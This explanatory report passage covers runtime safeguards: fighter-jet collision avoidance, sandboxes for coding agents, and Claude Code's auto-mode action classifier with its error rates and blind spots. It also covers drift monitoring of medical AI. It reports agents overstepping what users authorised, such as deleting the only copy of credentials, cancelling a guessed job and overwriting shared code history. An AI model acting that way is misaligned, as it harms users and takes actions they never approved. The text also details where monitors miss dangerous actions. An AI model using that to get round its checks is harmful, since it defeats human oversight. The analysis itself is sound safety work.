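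Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the primary controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision, and acts at the last moment. The company, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Some of these pilots might have recovered in time without it, though that seems unlikely for the unconscious student. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. These crashes account for three quarters of F-16 fatalities.

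The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out when an intervention would feel unnecessary, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that the system should wait until there were less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

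The system therefore has little effect on normal flying and, unlike an approval prompt, requires no attention from the pilot. But the same priorities create gaps in its protection. The system doesn't activate during landing or mid-air refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when the system detects a fault in something it depends on. The pilot can also turn it off or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.

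Newer designs intervene more gradually. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that blends the pilot's command with the backup's, shifting from full pilot control far from a limit to full backup control at the limit. They tested it on a modified F-16 with limits on altitude, acceleration and the area in which it could fly. The limits held in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot tried to break them. They designed the system to supervise AI pilots too, but a human flew the aircraft in these tests.

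Fixed limits and automatic monitors don't protect against harms that nobody specified. Auto GCAS won't stop a pilot from attacking the wrong target, and it needs a companion system to avoid other aircraft. Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that handles the most urgent danger first might pull up and cross the boundary, so guaranteeing each limit separately doesn't guarantee that all of them will hold at once.

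### Sandboxes for coding agents

The Simplex design needs a danger that software can measure, a way to predict it and a reliably safe manoeuvre. Conversations have none of these. Software can't calculate how many messages remain before someone reaches a crisis, and falling silent isn't a safe response to a person in distress. Even a robotaxi in front of a fire engine may have no safe manoeuvre. A coding agent is easier to restrict because refusing to run a command usually leaves things as they were.

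A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can reach. For example, the operating system might let the agent change files only in one project folder and contact only two servers. It blocks all other file changes and connections, however convincing the agent's reasons are. If the sandbox software works and the user set the boundaries correctly, the agent cannot change files outside the folder.

The guarantee doesn't cover actions inside the boundaries. In a test by Qu and colleagues, agents tidied a folder that held the only copy of a set of credentials. A sandbox around that folder would have allowed the deletion of the credentials. An agent with permission to update a company's website can still publish the wrong prices.

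A sandbox can also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Like any lockout, a sandbox has limits based on the tasks somebody expected, so an unexpected task may be impossible until the user loosens them. A user in a hurry may loosen them more than necessary.

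### A monitor that checks each action

Whether a command is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for, which a sandbox can't take into account. Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to make this judgment. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read or search go ahead without a check. The classifier checks other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, before they take effect, unless a narrow rule already allows them.

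The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has tried to take, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic left out the explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve something it should block. It left out the results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans this material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if anything looks suspicious. When Anthropic included everything, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. When it received only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest overeager ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

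Because of this choice, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. Its instructions are therefore to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In a real case like this at Anthropic, the agent had picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

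The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model processes the same information again, this time reasoning before it answers. The table shows the error rates Anthropic reported in March 2026.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
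| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage's quick check flagged, so it reduces unnecessary blocks but can't catch anything the quick check missed. It also wrongly clears some dangerous actions. Without the second stage, auto mode would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions in the test instead of about 40.

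The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample probably excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but incorrectly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier detects the overwriting but treats the cleanup request as permission for it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed its benefits.

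### When the monitor blocks something

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, auto mode at the March error rates would block about five harmless actions for every dangerous one it blocked. A person who got so many false alarms might start to ignore them. Auto mode instead gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer way to do the task, so after a mistaken block the agent usually just has to try again.

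Auto mode stops the agent and returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session. A run of blocks probably means either that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't or that the classifier has misunderstood the task, and the user can often tell which. With a 0.4% error rate, three particular actions in a row would all be blocked by mistake only about once in 16 million times if the errors were independent, but attempts at the same task aren't independent. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by accident, since the same error rate would produce 20 mistaken blocks in about 5,000 actions.

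This request for help is better timed than a prompt before every command, because it is rare and comes when something unusual has happened. However, actions that the classifier wrongly allows don't count towards either limit, so an agent could do damage without ever triggering a return to the user.

### The August results

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In its study, 1,053 testers rejected only 13.6% of the planted commands, while auto mode blocked 89% (937) of the same commands. Anthropic also found that auto mode performed the same regardless of session length. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier had improved since March, when it caught 83% of real overeager actions. The announcement doesn't include a new figure for how often auto mode blocks ordinary actions,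 but at the payroll company Gusto about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved each action and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is more realistic than a study with planted commands, but users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work. In addition, a language model judged how serious the harm was, and the sample excludes unflagged sessions.

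Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks and shared some with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Across the shared attacks and others that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests the change helped with new attacks as well as known ones, though it doesn't show how often the classifier misses an agent's own mistakes.

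Another test shows how hard it can be to tell what a monitor adds. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack agents by planting instructions in material they read, and none of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there was very little for auto mode to catch.

### Would a second check help?

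Having a person check the agent's actions as well might catch some of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Anthropic's study shows how much its testers would have helped, because they and the classifier assessed the same commands.

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

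The person would have caught 6 of the 116 misses, reducing them from 11.0% to 10.4% of all commands. But someone would have had to answer a prompt for every action the classifier allowed.

People rejected 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. Multiplying the two miss rates, 11.0% for auto mode and 86.4% for people, therefore overstates how much protection they provide together. It gives a combined miss rate of 9.5%, which implies that people would catch about 16 of the commands auto mode missed, but they caught 6. If the cases were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same command.

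The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

The second factor determines whether another layer is worth adding, and it can be very different from B's overall error rate. The testers made 143 catches. If these had included all 116 of auto mode's misses, the two checks together would have missed nothing, even though the testers would still have missed 86.4% of dangerous commands overall. The value of a second check therefore depends on whether it catches what the first one misses, so a weak check can add a lot and a strong one almost nothing.

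The value of a layer also depends on which protection is already in place. For the same pair of checks, adding a person to auto mode prevented 6 misses, while adding auto mode to a person prevented 800.

Anthropic didn't explain why the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Perhaps some dangerous commands looked harmless to both. Developers on their own projects also know what they meant by a request such as "clean up", but the testers didn't have that knowledge. In March, auto mode most often went wrong by misjudging what the user meant. In ordinary use, a person who reads the prompt may therefore catch more of the classifier's misses than the study suggests.

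A designer could use this by having the system ask what the user meant, as in the redesigned branch deletion, whenever a vague request is the only authorization for a dangerous action. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking would reduce the misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Fixed limits can provide a different kind of protection from either check because they don't depend on judgment. If a sandbox gives an agent no access to the production database, a misunderstanding about consent can't lead to deleted rows there. Auto mode's "hard denies" still depend partly on judgment. Under these rules, the classifier must never approve certain actions, such as sending private code outside the company, even if the user asks for them. The classifier doesn't have to decide whether the user consented, but it still has to recognize the action.

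The same reasoning applies to other layers. Two copies of a language model that check each other may miss the same cases. A probe of a model's internal activity could be more useful than a second text monitor, even if the probe is less accurate, but only if it catches cases that text monitors miss. Developers can check this by testing all their monitors on the same cases. They can then publish a table like the one above instead of a separate catch rate for each monitor.

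### Watching results after release

Checks on individual actions can miss a problem that appears only across many cases. Many American hospitals, for example, use a model from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43/0.65 = 2.2). The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because there were too many.

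Counting alerts is a simple form of monitoring that doesn't require knowing who really had sepsis. Waymo's alarm for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals works similarly. But a rise in alerts doesn't show that the model is wrong. Hospitals had cancelled many planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified.

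A stable alert rate doesn't show that a model is working, either. In a separate study of Michigan patients from before the pandemic, Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged had the condition. A monitor that checked only for changes would not have detected this problem.

To detect changes earlier, a hospital can compare the data entering a model with older data. One method is to train a second model to distinguish recent images from older ones. If it does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the images have changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared this method with two others, using about 130,000 retinal photos. This method did best overall and reliably detected changes in image quality with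 1,000 photos. But to detect a change in the proportion of men and women, it needed more than 30,000 photos, which could take a small clinic years to collect.

The more measurements the hospital monitors, the more false alarms it gets. Suppose it tests 100 measurements every week, such as age, blood pressure and image brightness, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. It will get about one false alarm a week. If it cuts that chance to 0.01%, false alarms fall to about one every two years, but real changes have to be larger or last longer to trigger an alarm. Even a real change may not matter, since a new camera can alter every image without affecting the diagnoses.

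Hospitals could avoid this problem by tracking accuracy directly, but they often have to wait for the correct answers. Suppose a tool normally detects 90% of cancers, and a hospital confirms five cancers a week. Over ten weeks, the tool should miss about five of the 50 cases. If the hospital sets an alarm at ten misses, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. But if the tool's detection rate falls to 80%, the chance of reaching ten misses in those ten weeks is still only 56%. If each diagnosis takes three months to confirm, an alarm at the end of the ten weeks would come more than five months after the change.

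Treatment can also change the outcome. If a correct sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. A tool that helps people could therefore appear to get worse.

Monitoring both a model's data and its accuracy is better than monitoring either alone. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) concluded that a model's performance alone is a poor indicator of whether its data have changed. A model can keep its average score while the patient population changes, then fail when the population changes further. Hospitals can also have specialists label a random sample of recent cases each month to get some correct answers without waiting for every outcome.

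There is still no settled standard for monitoring AI medical devices in use. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, was asking the public how to measure these devices' performance and how to detect and respond to changes in it. The agency already lets manufacturers get planned updates approved in advance, so they don't have to apply again for each one. That can shorten the time between finding a problem and fixing it, but hospitals need a way to treat patients in the meantime. If a hospital turns off a tool that reads scans, it needs enough doctors who still have the time and skill to read the scans themselves.
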